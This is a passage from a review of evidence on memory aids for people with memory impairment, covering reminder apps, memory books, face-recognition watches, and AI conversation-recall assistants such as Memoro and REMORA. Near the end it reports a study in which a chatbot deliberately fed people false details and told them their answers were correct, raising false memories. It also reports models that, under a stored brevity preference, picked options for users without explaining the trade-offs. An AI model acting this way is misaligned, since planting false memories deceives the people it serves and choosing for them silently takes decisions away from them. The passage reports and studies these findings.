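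That randomised comparison is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the fear that a reminder app speeds up decline. Half of the users opened the app 125 times or fewer in the first year, or about once every three days, which is not heavy reliance. The games might have offset a small harm, and the test is too coarse to detect a subtle loss in, for example, memory for conversations.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Compensatory Interventions in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury* (Hudes, 2021) reviewed 22 controlled trials of programmes that taught people to work around a poor memory, and combined the results of 12. Participants did moderately better than control groups at recalling words they had just heard (g = 0.43), and they kept the gain at follow-up. This shows that learning to compensate need not weaken memory. However, many of the programmes taught mental techniques, such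 as forming images, alongside or instead of external aids, so the results do not isolate the effect of carrying a notebook or phone.

Trials like these can also lose the people they are meant to study. In *AppReminders* (2023), a pilot trial of reminder apps after brain injury, 39 people enrolled but only 29 were randomised. Seven of the ten who left said the memory logs, timed texts and weekly phone calls were too demanding. Those who remained were presumably better organised than those who left, and so perhaps better able to use an app.

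Other trials don't directly measure whether people remember more. In *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* (2026), people with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia learned to use a voice assistant for reminders, lists and routines. After 12 weeks, they reported using more memory strategies than a control group did. A larger and longer trial will be needed to determine whether the program reduces forgetting.

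### Replaying personal events

Reminders help people remember what to do next, but the man outside the shop needs to remember what his neighbour told him last week. One way to help him is to record events as they happen and show him the recordings later.

SenseCam, a small camera worn around the neck, took photographs automatically throughout the day for the wearer to look through afterwards. An ordinary phone can do much the same. *Examining Mobile Technologies to Support Older Adults With Dementia* (Koo and Vizer, 2019) describes a system by De Leo and colleagues in which a phone took a picture every five minutes from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., about 145 a day. The phone sent the pictures to a server overnight, and the person with dementia received them as a slide show on DVD. People recalled recent events more accurately with the slide shows.

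A recording of this kind can work in two ways. It can stand in for a memory, as a shopping list does, so that the person looks things up instead of remembering them. Or it can prompt the person to recall the event, including parts that the pictures do not show. Each recall is practice at remembering, so a person who regularly uses recordings this way should remember more even when the device is switched off.

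The neuroscientist Morgan Barense and her colleagues at the University of Toronto designed an app called HippoCamera to work in the second way. They named it after the hippocampus, which is thought to replay recent experiences and so help make the memories last. The user films a short video of an event, adds a brief spoken description, and later watches the clip several times.

Drug Discovery News describes the team's study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Adults aged 61 to 76 used the app for either two or ten weeks. It selected only some of their events for replay. The researchers then asked them to describe everything they remembered about each event. Participants gave over 50% more details about the events they had replayed than about the others. According to Barense, every participant benefited, both immediately and three months later.

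Each person had filmed both kinds of event, so the difference must come from the replays and not the filming. This makes the result more convincing than a comparison between people who chose to use the app and people who did not. However, the study did not compare filmed events with unfilmed ones, so it cannot show whether stopping to make a video interferes with memory, as taking photographs did for some museum visitors.

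The team also scanned participants' brains while they watched their clips. Patterns of activity in the hippocampus differed more from one event to another when people had replayed the events. Craig Stark of the University of California, Irvine, a neuroscientist from outside the team, suggested that this might reflect "pattern separation", a process that keeps similar memories, such as two chats with the same neighbour on the same corner, from interfering with each other. His explanation still needs testing, but the improvement in recall does not depend on it.

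In the laboratory, people who expected to have a stored copy of information often remembered less of it. HippoCamera users also had a stored copy, but they reviewed it. This suggests that the man outside the shop could use a recording without interrupting the conversation, by listening to it beforehand. If he had played a half-minute summary of his neighbour's news on a few evenings during the week, he might have already known about the scan when he met her.

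This remains a guess for two reasons. The participants were older adults without dementia or amnesia, and a method that works by engaging the hippocampus may help much less if the hippocampus is badly damaged. The participants also chose which events to film, and people are more likely to film a grandchild's birthday than a chat outside a shop. Someone with a poor memory cannot always tell at the time which remark will matter later.

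### Memory wallets and memory books

The longest line of research on conversation aids began with the "memory wallet," which the speech-language pathologist Michelle Bourgeois developed in the 1980s for people with dementia. *Developing a Memory and Communication App for Persons Living With Dementia* (Brown, Ruggiano and colleagues, 2023) describes the wallet as having 30 pages, each with one photograph and a sentence of five to seven words. A page might show a wedding picture with the words "I married John in June 1952."

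The memory wallet relies on reading, a skill so well practised that many people keep it well into dementia. Because the wallet stays in view, someone who loses track halfway through a sentence can look down and find the topic again, which reduces the load on working memory. It also gives the conversation partner something to ask about.

In the first study, people in the middle stage of dementia made more on-topic statements, and fewer ambiguous, repetitive and mistaken ones, when they had the wallet. Later studies with books of various sizes had similar results if the print was large enough and the content was personal. Some carers found they could answer a relative's repeated question by pointing to the right page. Bourgeois co-wrote Brown and colleagues' account, so it may be somewhat favourable.

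Egan, Bérubé and colleagues (2010) report more mixed results from the same studies in *Methods to Enhance Verbal Communication between Individuals with Alzheimer's Disease*. The first study, published in 1990, had three participants, all women with probable Alzheimer's disease whose husbands had learned to use the wallet with them. Only one husband thought his wife's communication had improved. In a 1996 study at a day centre, all four participants made more factual statements and fewer ambiguous ones, but only one became less repetitive, and one made slightly more errors.

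Most of these early studies measured each person's conversation several times before and after introducing the book. If people get the book at different times and each person's conversation changes just when they get it, the book is a likely cause. But studies of single patients leave it unclear how many people a book would help.

Two randomised trials from 2001 did not settle the matter. Both took place in nursing homes, where the staff received training as well as the books. Mini-Mental State scores show that the residents were much more impaired than the people in the trial of the tablet app.

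| | Bourgeois and colleagues | Burgio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with and without the book | 33 and 33 | 34 and 33 |
| Average Mini-Mental State score (out of 30) | 11.9 and 13.1 | 13.5 and 12.9 |
| Staff training | Using the book | Using the book, plus general communication skills |
| What the researchers measured | A five-minute conversation with a nursing assistant | Coherent talk with nursing assistants |
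| Result | More statements, and more informative ones | No significant difference |

In Bourgeois and colleagues' trial, residents with a book said more in total, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and made more informative statements, by 2.71 standard deviations. An effect as large as the second is rare in any kind of therapy, and it is hard to reconcile with the difference of only 0.25 standard deviations in a related measure, the number of separate pieces of information in what residents said. The trial found no significant difference in errors, repetition or ambiguous statements, although improvements in all three were reported with the original wallet.

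The two trials may disagree because they measured different things. One measured five-minute conversations, which give people a good opportunity to open a memory book. Burgio and colleagues studied how staff and residents talked during care routines, when a nursing assistant helping someone dress has no free hand to hold a book. If so, the book helps when two people sit down to use it but makes little difference during the rest of the day. The trials also cannot separate the effect of the book from that of the training, since residents in the comparison groups had neither.

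Egan and colleagues classed both trials as lower quality. To count as high quality, a trial had to conceal in advance which group the next person would join, keep assessors unaware of who was in which group where possible, include everyone in the analysis, recruit enough people and follow up at least 80% of them. The reviewers still gave memory aids combined with carer training the middle of their three grades of recommendation, because no other method had clearer support. The only high-quality trial among the 13 studies they reviewed tested regular conversation rather than memory aids. Residents with severe impairment talked in pairs, either sitting or walking, for half an hour a day, five days a week. After 16 weeks they communicated no better than residents who had not taken part, and if anything slightly worse.

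The review also found that memory books helped people talk better about the topics in the book but not about other topics, and that the benefit tended to fade without continued staff training. In one study of eight nursing home residents, coherent speech rose from 4.9% of the observed time to 8.4% after they received books and the staff were trained. A month later it had fallen to 4.1%. This suggests that the benefit depended partly on staff remembering to use the books. It does not show that the books weakened anyone's ability, because the residents ended up roughly where they had started.

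Life story books are similar to memory books. A person with dementia and their family collect photographs, captions and stories from the person's life, which relatives or staff then use in conversation and care. Subramaniam, Thillainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Life Story Book to enhance communication in persons with dementia*, summarised seven earlier reviews. Six reported better communication, and the seventh surveyed available materials without examining effects. The agreement among the six is weaker evidence than it appears, because they define a life story book in different ways (some had two pages and others 70) and few of the underlying studies measured communication quantitatively. Subramaniam and colleagues call for more research on this point.

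These books may help partly by informing the other person in the conversation, who can still learn easily. A nursing assistant who knows that a resident used to drive a bus can ask him about it, because the book has given them common ground. A device that speaks only into the ear of the person with memory loss lacks this advantage.

Some researchers have moved such books onto tablets. Koo and Vizer describe a study by Ekström and colleagues in which a personalised communication book on a tablet helped people with dementia and their carers find topics, and helped the people with dementia start conversations. Brown and colleagues' app, My PATI, lets carers update the pictures, but it is mainly for choosing things such as clothes and breakfast. When they reported on it, two people with dementia and three carers had tried it, with continuing guidance.

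Conversation has received little attention from developers. Koo and Vizer found 24 studies of phones and tablets for people with dementia, of which seven concerned tracking a person's location and only two concerned social interaction. One of those two was Ekström's, and the other proposed a system for recognising faces that its designers had not yet tried with patients.

### A watch that names faces

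A different team tried such a system, the Social Support Aid. The user wears a phone around the neck with its camera facing outwards, and a smartwatch. When the system recognises a face, the watch vibrates and shows a photograph, the person's name and how the wearer knows them. The system can store up to 1,000 faces, but somebody must first type in each person's details and photograph their face from several angles.

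The aid would remind a user of a neighbour's name, but not of her news. In early testing, seven people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and their carers watched a demonstration, received some training and gave their opinions. They thought the aid would be useful in social situations and understood how to use it.

*A Web-Based Mobile App With a Smartwatch to Support Social Engagement* (McCarron, Zmora and Gaugler, 2019) reports a six-month randomised trial with 48 people who had memory loss. Their average age was 75, and 60% had been diagnosed with dementia. Twenty received the app and smartwatch, and 28 continued their usual care. Those who received the system could use it as much or as little as they wanted, and the researchers did not record how much they used it.

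The trial measured social engagement indirectly. Carers rated how satisfied participants were with visits, phone calls, letters and computer messages, how often they took part in pleasant activities, and how they felt. Thirteen participants without an available carer answered for themselves. The trial did not test whether wearers came up with more names than before, so it does not show whether the device worked at its basic task.

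The device made no significant difference to any of these measures. Satisfaction with visits, on a scale from 1 (very satisfied) to 5 (very dissatisfied), went from 1.84 to 2.40 in the group with the device and from 1.85 to 1.89 in the other. Satisfaction fell more in the group with the device, but with so few people this could well be chance. A trial of this size would probably detect only a large effect, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit or harm. All four people who left the trial early were in the group with the device.

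Users gave the device an average of 3.1 out of 5 for practicality and usefulness. The highest rating, just over 4, was for the clarity of the instructions. The lowest, 2.5 after six months, was for the statement that they felt more at ease in social situations, which was the purpose of the device.

Interviews with 13 participants and carers help to explain this. Many people had stopped using it. Adding faces was slow and often failed, and families felt awkward asking acquaintances to stand still and turn their heads for the camera, even though the most useful names would have been those of people such as a neighbour met once a month. Families instead added close relatives and friends, whom the person usually recognised anyway.

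The watch was also slow to show names. One woman said that by the time a name appeared, her husband had already asked her who the person was. The camera worked poorly in dim light and outdoors, and it confused one couple's son with their son-in-law, both of whom were bald and had beards.

Some people could not make sense of the device. The wearer has to notice the vibration, remember what it means, read a small line of text and connect the name to the face in front of them. One man looked at the watch and wondered what he was supposed to do next. His wife said his anxiety "went through the roof". Another carer found that the device distracted her husband from the conversation it was meant to support. Looking after the device also added to some carers' work.

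Memory aids also did not always fit people's lives. One woman never left her husband alone in company, so she could supply names herself. He met less familiar people only at a day service and a choir for people with dementia, where everyone already wore name tags. Another participant refused to wear a large phone around her neck because it drew attention to her. In Baylor University's *Older Adults Can Improve Prospective Memory Functioning Using Smartphone Technology*, Scullin argues that smartphones carry little stigma and are therefore easier to adopt for the long term, but this may apply only to phones that are not worn visibly.

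A few people did benefit. One wife said her husband gained confidence because "he didn't have to rely on me giving cues". Another carer found that friends were delighted when the phone recognised them, which gave everyone something to talk about. Their delight may have been partly due to novelty, but starting a conversation is a benefit even if the name was not needed.

Several participants suggested adding people from existing photographs and replacing the phone with a small camera in a brooch or pendant. One man whose hearing aids had a wireless connection wanted to hear the name through them instead of reading it. That would be more discreet, but the spoken name would compete with the other person's speech.

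In a later study, *User Perceptions of a Technology-Based Social Memory Aid*, Horn, Albers and colleagues (2021) interviewed 20 people with mild to moderate memory concerns, each with a family carer, about a similar device called Smartwatch Reminder. It shows the name, photograph and relationship of people nearby. The pairs expected it to be easy to use and to make socialising less stressful for both of them. However, they had only watched a demonstration over video and had not used the device, so these early opinions could be misleading.

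People were just as hopeful after the first demonstration of the Social Support Aid, but the trial that followed disappointed most of them. The 20 pairs noticed that the device recognises only people who have installed its app, which again favours close family over acquaintances. They also noticed that it gives prompts only during an encounter, when the wearer is already under pressure. A reminder before a visit would give the wearer time to read it and perhaps look at some photographs.

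Smartwatches may be less useful as memory aids if people find them hard to use. Sanders and Boot (2023), in *Usability of the Smartwatch as a Reminder Aid for Older Adults*, asked 27 people over 60 to complete a short survey every day for ten days, with reminders from a smartwatch. Some had normal memory and thinking, while others had mild cognitive impairment, a brain injury or a stroke. They rated the watches as fairly hard to use, and the reminders had no clear effect on whether they remembered the survey. People who thought their memory was poor and people who did not differed in how useful they found the watch, so how people judge their own memory may affect whether they choose to use one.

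### Ordinary conversations and longer use

In the trials of conversation aids, researchers measured five minutes of talk with a nursing assistant, observed people for short periods in a nursing home, or asked a carer to rate how satisfied someone was with visits. No trial followed people through an ordinary week to find out how often they talked, for how long and with whom. This gap is common. When Egan and colleagues rejected a paper, almost a third of the time it was because the researchers had measured something other than conversation, such as the ability to name objects or carers' knowledge of good communication.

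Counting statements can also be misleading. A man who reads the captions in his memory book aloud will make plenty of accurate, on-topic statements, but his daughter may not find it a good conversation if she heard them all the day before. A better trial would also record who raises new topics, how often the speakers misunderstand each other, and whether the conversation partner enjoyed it and wants to come back.

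The trials are also too short to show what happens when people come to rely on an aid. The Social Support Aid trial lasted six months, but many participants barely used the device, so they had little chance to become dependent on it. The tablet app trial lasted 18 months, but it was not about conversation. Population studies follow people for much longer, but they cannot randomly assign who uses technology.

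Wilson and colleagues' crossover design could fill part of this gap. Researchers could give people a conversation aid for some months, take it away, and test whether they remember names and recent news better or worse than people still waiting for one. The waiting group is essential when the disease is progressive. The comparison group could also receive a device. In *Evaluation of NeuroPage as a memory aid for people with multiple sclerosis*, people received text messages in both conditions, but in one the messages were unrelated to memory. This helps separate the effect of a reminder from that of regular contact.

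Such a trial would need an aid that people keep using. A memory wallet covers 30 topics chosen in advance, and the Social Support Aid could recognize only the faces that someone had entered. AI systems that record and search speech remove much of that preparation and can store last week's news as well as names.

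## Tests of AI assistants that recall details from conversations

Researchers have tested conversational memory assistants only on small groups for short periods, and the most detailed experiment involved young adults with normal memory. The tests tell us more about whether the software finds the right fact than about whether someone with memory impairment can use it in conversation.

### How Memoro finds an answer

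Zulfikar and colleagues published each step in the design of Memoro, the headset system described earlier. A microphone picks up both the wearer and the other speaker, and speech recognition software continuously transcribes what they say. A buffer holds the last 75 characters, roughly a sentence or two, to represent the current conversation. As new words arrive, the software moves the oldest ones out of the buffer and stores them in timestamped blocks.

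The software stores each block with a vector, here a list of 384 numbers that represents the meaning of the text. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so it can find related passages even if they share no words with a question. For example, the question "What are his outdoor hobbies?" can find the stored sentence "He likes to hike and jog".

The wearer holds down a button to ask a question. The software adds the current conversation to the question, finds the ten stored blocks closest in meaning and passes them to a language model. The model composes an answer and then shortens it, for example from "Her name is Sarah" to "Sarah". The wearer hears the answer through a bone-conduction headset, which carries sound through the skull and leaves the ears free to hear the other speaker.

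If the wearer presses the button without asking anything, the model first guesses the question from the current conversation. Suppose the man outside the shop had been wearing Memoro for the past week. His neighbour says, "We got the results. It isn't good," and he presses the button. The model might guess that he wants to know which results she means, find last week's remark about the scan, and answer "husband's scan".

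However, Memoro does not recognise who is speaking. If the man's sister has also been waiting for test results, the search could return her news instead of his neighbour's.

### An experiment with invented acquaintances

In the 2024 experiment, 20 people aged 18 to 32 heard two-minute introductions to four fictional people, with many details about their jobs, families and hobbies. After each introduction, participants did arithmetic to clear their short-term memory, then talked about that person with a researcher, who asked two general questions and four specific ones. Each participant had one conversation without a device and three with different versions of the assistant. The basic version ignored the current conversation and answered in full sentences.

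| | No device | Basic version | Asking aloud | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in recall (out of 100) | 43 | 75 | 80 | 77 |
| Difficulty of recall (out of 100) | 65 | 41 | 27 | 34 |
| Naturalness of own behaviour (out of 7) | 5.75 | 4.30 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| Correct answers from the device | – | 80.3% | 84.0% | 70.7% |
| Wrong answers | – | 2.9% | 6.7% | 23.5% |
| Errors from mishearing | – | 3.9% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
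| Device correctly had no answer | – | 11.7% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

The first three rows are participants' own ratings. Nobody counted how many details they got right in conversation, so the rise in confidence shows only that people felt better able to remember while using the device, which is to be expected when it was giving them the answers. The experiment also did not test whether participants later remembered the fictional people better or worse without the device.

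When the device had to infer the question, it was wrong almost a quarter of the time. One participant was trying to remember the surname of an author called Ursula, but the model inferred a request for a list of the fictional person's hobbies. Participants could recognise wrong answers and ask again, but they had heard the right answer only minutes earlier. A person with amnesia might repeat a wrong answer without realising it was wrong.

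Even so, half the participants liked guessing best. One said it seemed rude to question a device while talking to someone. Another preferred asking aloud because the other person could then tell what was going on.

Zulfikar and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that Memoro preserved the quality of conversation. They base this on participants' ratings of their attention, concentration, eye contact and relaxation, which did not differ significantly with and without it. But ratings of naturalness fell by more than a point with every version. With 20 participants, the study could also have missed a modest loss of concentration or eye contact, and the differences in both were close to statistical significance. Only the wearers gave ratings, so the study does not show what the other person thought of the conversation.

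Delay is part of the problem. Participants took an average of 2.9 seconds to ask a question aloud, and the device took another 1.3 seconds to begin its answer. Guessing took 2.3 seconds. Both delays are much longer than the usual gap between speakers.

Four participants preferred having no device to having any version of it. They included the only two who rated their memory for spoken information as extremely good. This fits the rule from Gilbert's reminder task that people with good memories gain least from an unreliable aid, but two people are too few to confirm it.

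### Ten days of ordinary use

The Memoro team has since tested a second version, which picks out commitments from the wearer's own speech, reminds the wearer of them later, and summarises each day's conversations. Ten people aged 60 to 86 wore it for ten days in their everyday lives. Zulfikar and colleagues report that the participants recorded more than 140 hours of speech and used the device's memory over 460 times, an average of about an hour and a half of speech and four or five uses per person per day.

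Participants tended to plan with the assistant in the morning, ask it for support during the day, and review their conversations at night. They used it to manage appointments, recover forgotten details and prepare for sensitive conversations. The team concludes that older adults come to see continuous recording as "integral" instead of intrusive when it is immediately useful.

This is encouraging, because many families soon stopped using the earlier face-recognition watch. But people who volunteer to wear a recorder for ten days probably mind recording less than most, and the novelty may not have worn off in that time. The 2024 paper is still the only one on Zulfikar and colleagues' list of publications for the project. Their summary of the field study gives no accuracy figures or memory scores with or without the device.

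The evening reviews are worth testing properly, because a spoken or written summary might strengthen memory as the HippoCamera videos did. If so, the same device could weaken memory when people consult it during conversation and strengthen it when they review a summary at bedtime.

### Searching a year of conversations

In the 2024 experiment, Memoro had only a short introduction to search. Someone who wore a recorder for a year would collect thousands of conversations, many about the same people and subjects. Memoro also ran on GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. Newer models would probably make better guesses about what the wearer wants, but they can answer correctly only if the search finds the right passage.

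Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*, tested this with an invented year in one person's life. A language model wrote the conversations, and people checked them for contradictions. The researchers then asked 1,717 questions, each at a particular point in the year, so that the software could use only what the person had heard by then. They compared four ways of storing the conversations. These are the scores with Qwen-Plus, the stronger of the two language models in the main comparison, when it had to answer in its own words:

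| What the system stores | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full text | 46% |
| Full text with added tags and links | 50% |
| A summary of each passage | 40% |
| Short separate facts | 20% |

The simple method, which is close to Memoro's, did nearly as well as the more elaborate one that also kept the full text, and much better than the two that condensed it. Summaries are easier to store and read, but they leave out details that seemed unimportant at the time, which could easily include a neighbour's passing mention of a scan.

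With full-text storage, the software correctly answered 74% of questions about a specific detail, but only 37% of questions about when something happened and 33% of questions that required combining several events. Accuracy also fell over the year as there was more to search. Multiple-choice scores were much higher, at about 75%, but people asking questions in daily life usually don't have four possible answers to supply.

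These results may be optimistic, because the conversations were clean written text. Zheng and colleagues first tried to transcribe a week of recordings from six people wearing cameras, but noise made the transcripts so poor that they instead had a language model write conversations based on summaries of the recordings. The results may also understate what newer models could do, since neither language model tested is close to the strongest ones of late 2026.

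### Better searches in REMORA

The man most needs to ask, "What did my neighbour tell me last week?" The question mentions a person and a time but no subject, so a search by meaning has little to match. REMORA, a memory assistant for ordinary phones and web browsers, addresses this by searching in four ways: by matching words, by meaning, by links to people and objects, and by how recent or nearby something was (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, *REMORA*, 2026).

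Each search produces a ranked list of records. REMORA combines the lists by giving each record a score, which is the sum of 1 / (60 + rank) over every list in which it appears. A record of an unrelated chat that comes first in the search by meaning and appears in no other list scores 1/61, or about 0.016. The neighbour's remark about the scan is tenth by meaning but third among records linked to her, so it scores 1/70 + 1/63, or about 0.030, and ranks higher. This works only if the software correctly identified her as the speaker last week.

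REMORA also keeps the original words beside its summary and shows which conversation an answer came from. If the records do not contain an answer, it is meant to report that the memory is not available. This currently depends on the language model following an instruction, because the system does not automatically reject weak search results. The reference links to a whole conversation instead of the relevant sentence, so someone with poor concentration could have a lot to read.

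Ten people who said they had memory difficulties tried REMORA in a pilot study. They recorded a short scripted conversation and later asked for details such as a name, an appointment or the location of an object. They also asked about something nobody had mentioned, to test whether REMORA would make up an answer. REMORA usually found the right information when asked direct questions, and short answers were easier to use than long ones. Background noise, overlapping speech and questions worded differently from the record caused problems.

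Jawaid and colleagues report these observations without success rates. They have prepared 250 questions about 25 conversations, including 70 that are deliberately unanswerable, but have not yet reported how accurately REMORA finds records or how often it correctly declines to answer. The pilot shows that people with memory difficulties can learn from a brief explanation to record conversations and ask about them, but not whether they can trust the answers.

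### Why misheard words are dangerous

The REMORA team measured how accurately its software recognized speech. The usual measure is the word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of words the software replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words spoken.

| Recording | Wrong words | Missing words | Added words | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
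| Clear reading | 5.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| With moderate noise | 8.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| With loud noise | 9.9% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 10.6% |
| With echo | 9.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

As the noise increased, the software wrote down wrong words and almost never left gaps. A mild echo, like that in an ordinary room, raised the error rate about as much as moderate noise did. The recordings were of people reading aloud, so real conversation, with its interruptions and half-finished sentences, would probably be harder to transcribe. Many errors would be harmless, such as "a" for "the", and the error rate does not measure how many would change a fact.

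A wrong word in a transcript can be harder to notice than a gap because it can look normal. If the neighbour says that her husband's next appointment is on Thursday and the software writes "Tuesday", the man may offer a lift on the wrong day. Someone with a good memory might think that Tuesday sounds wrong, but the man has the device because he cannot check the transcript against his own memory.

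Telling the language model to use only stored records does not help, because the record is wrong. Jawaid and colleagues suggest that users who doubt an answer should read the original transcript. That would reveal a mistake in the summary, but not this one, because the transcript contains the same misheard word. He would have to listen to the recording or ask the neighbour again.

### When a wrong detail becomes a memory

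A wrong answer might also change what a person remembers. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports an experiment in which a chatbot questioned people about a robbery, slipped in false information, such as that the robbers had arrived by car, and told people their answers were correct. Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group had nearly three times as many false memories as a control group, and about 1.7 times as many as people who had answered misleading questions in a survey. A week later, 36.8% of the chatbot group's responses still reflected false memories.

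The researchers designed that chatbot to mislead, so the result does not show how often a memory assistant's accidental errors would have the same effect. But the assistant's mistakes are more persuasive because its owner believes it was recording at the time. The risk may be greatest for people with partial memories, who can combine a wrong detail with what they do remember. No one appears to have tested this with recordings of people's own conversations.

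Even accurate reminders could distort memory. Zulfikar and colleagues cite earlier psychological research showing that recalling some memories strengthens them and can weaken related ones. If an assistant regularly mentions that a neighbour's husband is ill but never mentions her garden, the user may come to remember her mainly as someone with a sick husband.

### Outdated and mistaken beliefs about the user

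An assistant that stores months of conversation also accumulates information about its user, which can become outdated. A man who enjoyed big family dinners may prefer quiet visits after his wife dies, without ever saying so. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether language models detect such changes. On 200 questions, the researchers compared conversations that only implied a change in preference with versions that stated it.

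| Evidence in the conversations | GPT-6 Astra: implied | GPT-6 Astra: stated | Gemini 4 Argon: implied | Gemini 4 Argon: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a life event pointed to the change | 20% | 47% | 51% | 63% |
| The user also expressed the new preference later | 35% | 52% | 66% | 76% |

Both models are recent and highly capable, but they often missed changes that a close friend might have noticed. Stating the change helped considerably, though GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong. People with memory impairment may be less likely to correct the assistant because they might not remember what they told it before.

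Other errors arise when software saves the assistant's ideas. In one case in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant made a suggestion and the user changed the subject. A memory system called LangMem then stored the suggestion as her preference. If an assistant later told a user with poor memory that this was what she wanted, she might well believe it.

Memoro's users disliked long answers, and several said they interrupted the conversation. But *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a stored preference for short answers can lead models to make choices on the user's behalf. The researchers asked about decisions that depend on personal priorities, such as which type of life insurance to buy. With neutral information in memory, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With a stored preference for brevity, Gemini picked an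 option without explaining it in 38% of answers and DeepSeek in 33%, while the other three models did so in 3% to 15%. A one-word reply is fine for recalling a neighbour's name, but it is a poor way to answer a question about whether to move in with someone.

These three studies tested assistants through text, not devices that people wear in conversation. Their findings matter more as memory assistants begin to give unprompted advice and manage appointments, which the newer version of Memoro partly does.

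### Consent from the people recorded

A recording of a conversation includes someone else's voice, so the user needs that person's consent to use the device. Zulfikar and colleagues assumed that everyone had agreed to be recorded, and noted that recording people without their knowledge is illegal in some places. Their laboratory experiment avoided the problem by using fictional acquaintances, and the REMORA pilot used scripted conversations.

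The REMORA team also surveyed 50 people about an assistant that would listen to their conversations with consent. Thirty-two answered "yes" or "maybe" when asked whether they would be comfortable with it, and 46 were at least slightly concerned about privacy. The survey asked people about using the device themselves, and a neighbour who gains nothing from it may be less willing to be recorded. Jawaid and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their privacy protections with bystanders.

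The man would have had to ask his neighbour for permission to record her last week, before she mentioned the scan. Asking might have revealed his memory problem, and she might have kept the news to herself. It would be much easier to get lasting permission from a spouse or close friend. A recorder could still be useful with them, because someone who always recognises his wife may forget what she said at breakfast.

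The wearer's consent is also a concern, because a person with dementia may agree to wear a recorder and later forget that it is on, perhaps while discussing money or health. A visible recording light could remind the wearer and inform everyone else.

Some privacy measures make the assistant less reliable. Zheng and colleagues suggest letting users have raw recordings deleted within 24 hours, and Zulfikar and colleagues suggest storing notes instead of full transcripts. But without the audio, nobody can check whether a word was misheard, and condensed notes lost many details in the test of a simulated year. Keeping the full recording on the owner's own device for a few weeks might be a reasonable compromise, if the people recorded agree.

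REMORA lets users delete a record and everything in the database that came from it, including its summary and links. This would let a neighbour change her mind about being recorded. The researchers have not yet checked whether copies remain in the logs of outside companies that process the speech. REMORA is also meant to withhold unrequested reminders that would speak another person's private information aloud, since people nearby might hear them.

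### AI companions for reminiscing

Other systems collect a person's memories by talking with them. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (Rahman, Nasri and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice companion designed with the help of 11 older adults. MeBo asks about earlier experiences, stores the answers, and can return to them in later conversations. Users can see and delete what it has stored, and can involve their families.

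Twenty older adults tried MeBo in a single session. They rated its usability 87.75 out of 100 and reported better mood and more social connection afterwards than before. The study had no comparison group that reminisced with a person or looked through a photograph album, so the improvement may have come from the pleasure of telling stories. A single session also cannot show whether people would still welcome MeBo's long memory after months of use.

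In *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture*, Zhao, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested a dementia-care robot that leads conversations about a person's life. Families enter photographs and biographical details through a website, and the software adapts the robot's replies to the person's apparent emotions. The robot replied in under six seconds, and participants and carers gave positive feedback.

The robot resembles a memory book that also asks questions. It could give someone an enjoyable half hour when no visitor is available, but neither of these AI tests measured whether people had more or better conversations with family and friends. A six-second pause would be very long between two people, though it may be acceptable with a robot.

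### Smart glasses for memory loss

Glasses with a microphone, camera and small display could in principle recognise the neighbour and show her news beside her face. Several research systems already do parts of this. Jawaid and colleagues describe AR Secretary Agent, which uses augmented-reality glasses and a language model to summarise meetings for later recall. ProMemAssist estimates the load on the wearer's working memory before deciding whether a reminder is worth the interruption. MemPal uses a camera and spoken questions to help older adults find lost objects at home, a more limited task than recalling a conversation.

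Companies have made broader claims. Meta's *Helping People With Memory Loss Find Their Way With AI Glasses* describes a workshop with American military veterans who had memory loss or brain injuries. Participants said that Aria Gen 2, Meta's research glasses, could help them remember everyday tasks and find their keys. Some also liked a feature on Ray-Ban Meta glasses that helped them stay focused on the person they were talking to. One veteran said that she often forgot medicines and meetings and that the glasses made her feel like everyone else.

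Meta says its glasses could help people remember details of conversations, but reports no measurements of how much anyone remembered. The workshop is good evidence of what veterans want, but not of whether the glasses work. The hopeful first reactions to the Social Support Aid are a reason for caution.

More evidence supports CrossSense, a British system of glasses and an app for people with early-stage dementia. Its AI companion, Wispy, identifies objects through the glasses and talks the wearer through tasks such as making tea. According to LSE's *Innovation by design inside the Longitude Prize on Dementia*, it is also meant to help people recognise and greet relatives. CrossSense won the £1 million Longitude Prize on Dementia in 2026, and its makers plan to start selling it early in 2027. The glasses will cost £1,000 and the app £50 a month, a total of £1,600 in the first year.

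Alzheimer's Society's *'A friend in the house'* states that 300 people took part in trials over three years, and that three out of four reported a significant improvement in quality of life. The article does not mention a comparison group or explain how the researchers measured quality of life. The charity helped fund the prize, so it is not an impartial source.

In the University of Sussex study of CrossSense, researchers visited people at home for a single session of up to two hours, and participants did tasks with and without the glasses, according to Join Dementia Research, a British service that matches volunteers with studies. The study was not designed to test regular use. One tester told the charity that she was impressed by scientific evidence that regular use of the glasses improved memory.

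The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026) reports that 23 people with dementia took part, each with a carer. Without the glasses, they correctly named 46% of household items, and the newsletter says the benefits continued after the glasses came off. Remembering an object's name later in the same visit, after hearing it, is different from a lasting improvement in memory. Naming a mug is also very different from recalling what a neighbour said. CrossSense needs Wi-Fi and currently works only at home, so it could not yet help the man outside the shop.

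## Trials of AI conversation practice for autistic people

Practising with an AI before a conversation is the opposite of offloading because it adds to the user's mental work. The right test of a practice program is therefore how well people converse without help. The best evidence comes from Noora, a chatbot that trains autistic people to reply when someone shares good or bad news.

### A session with Noora

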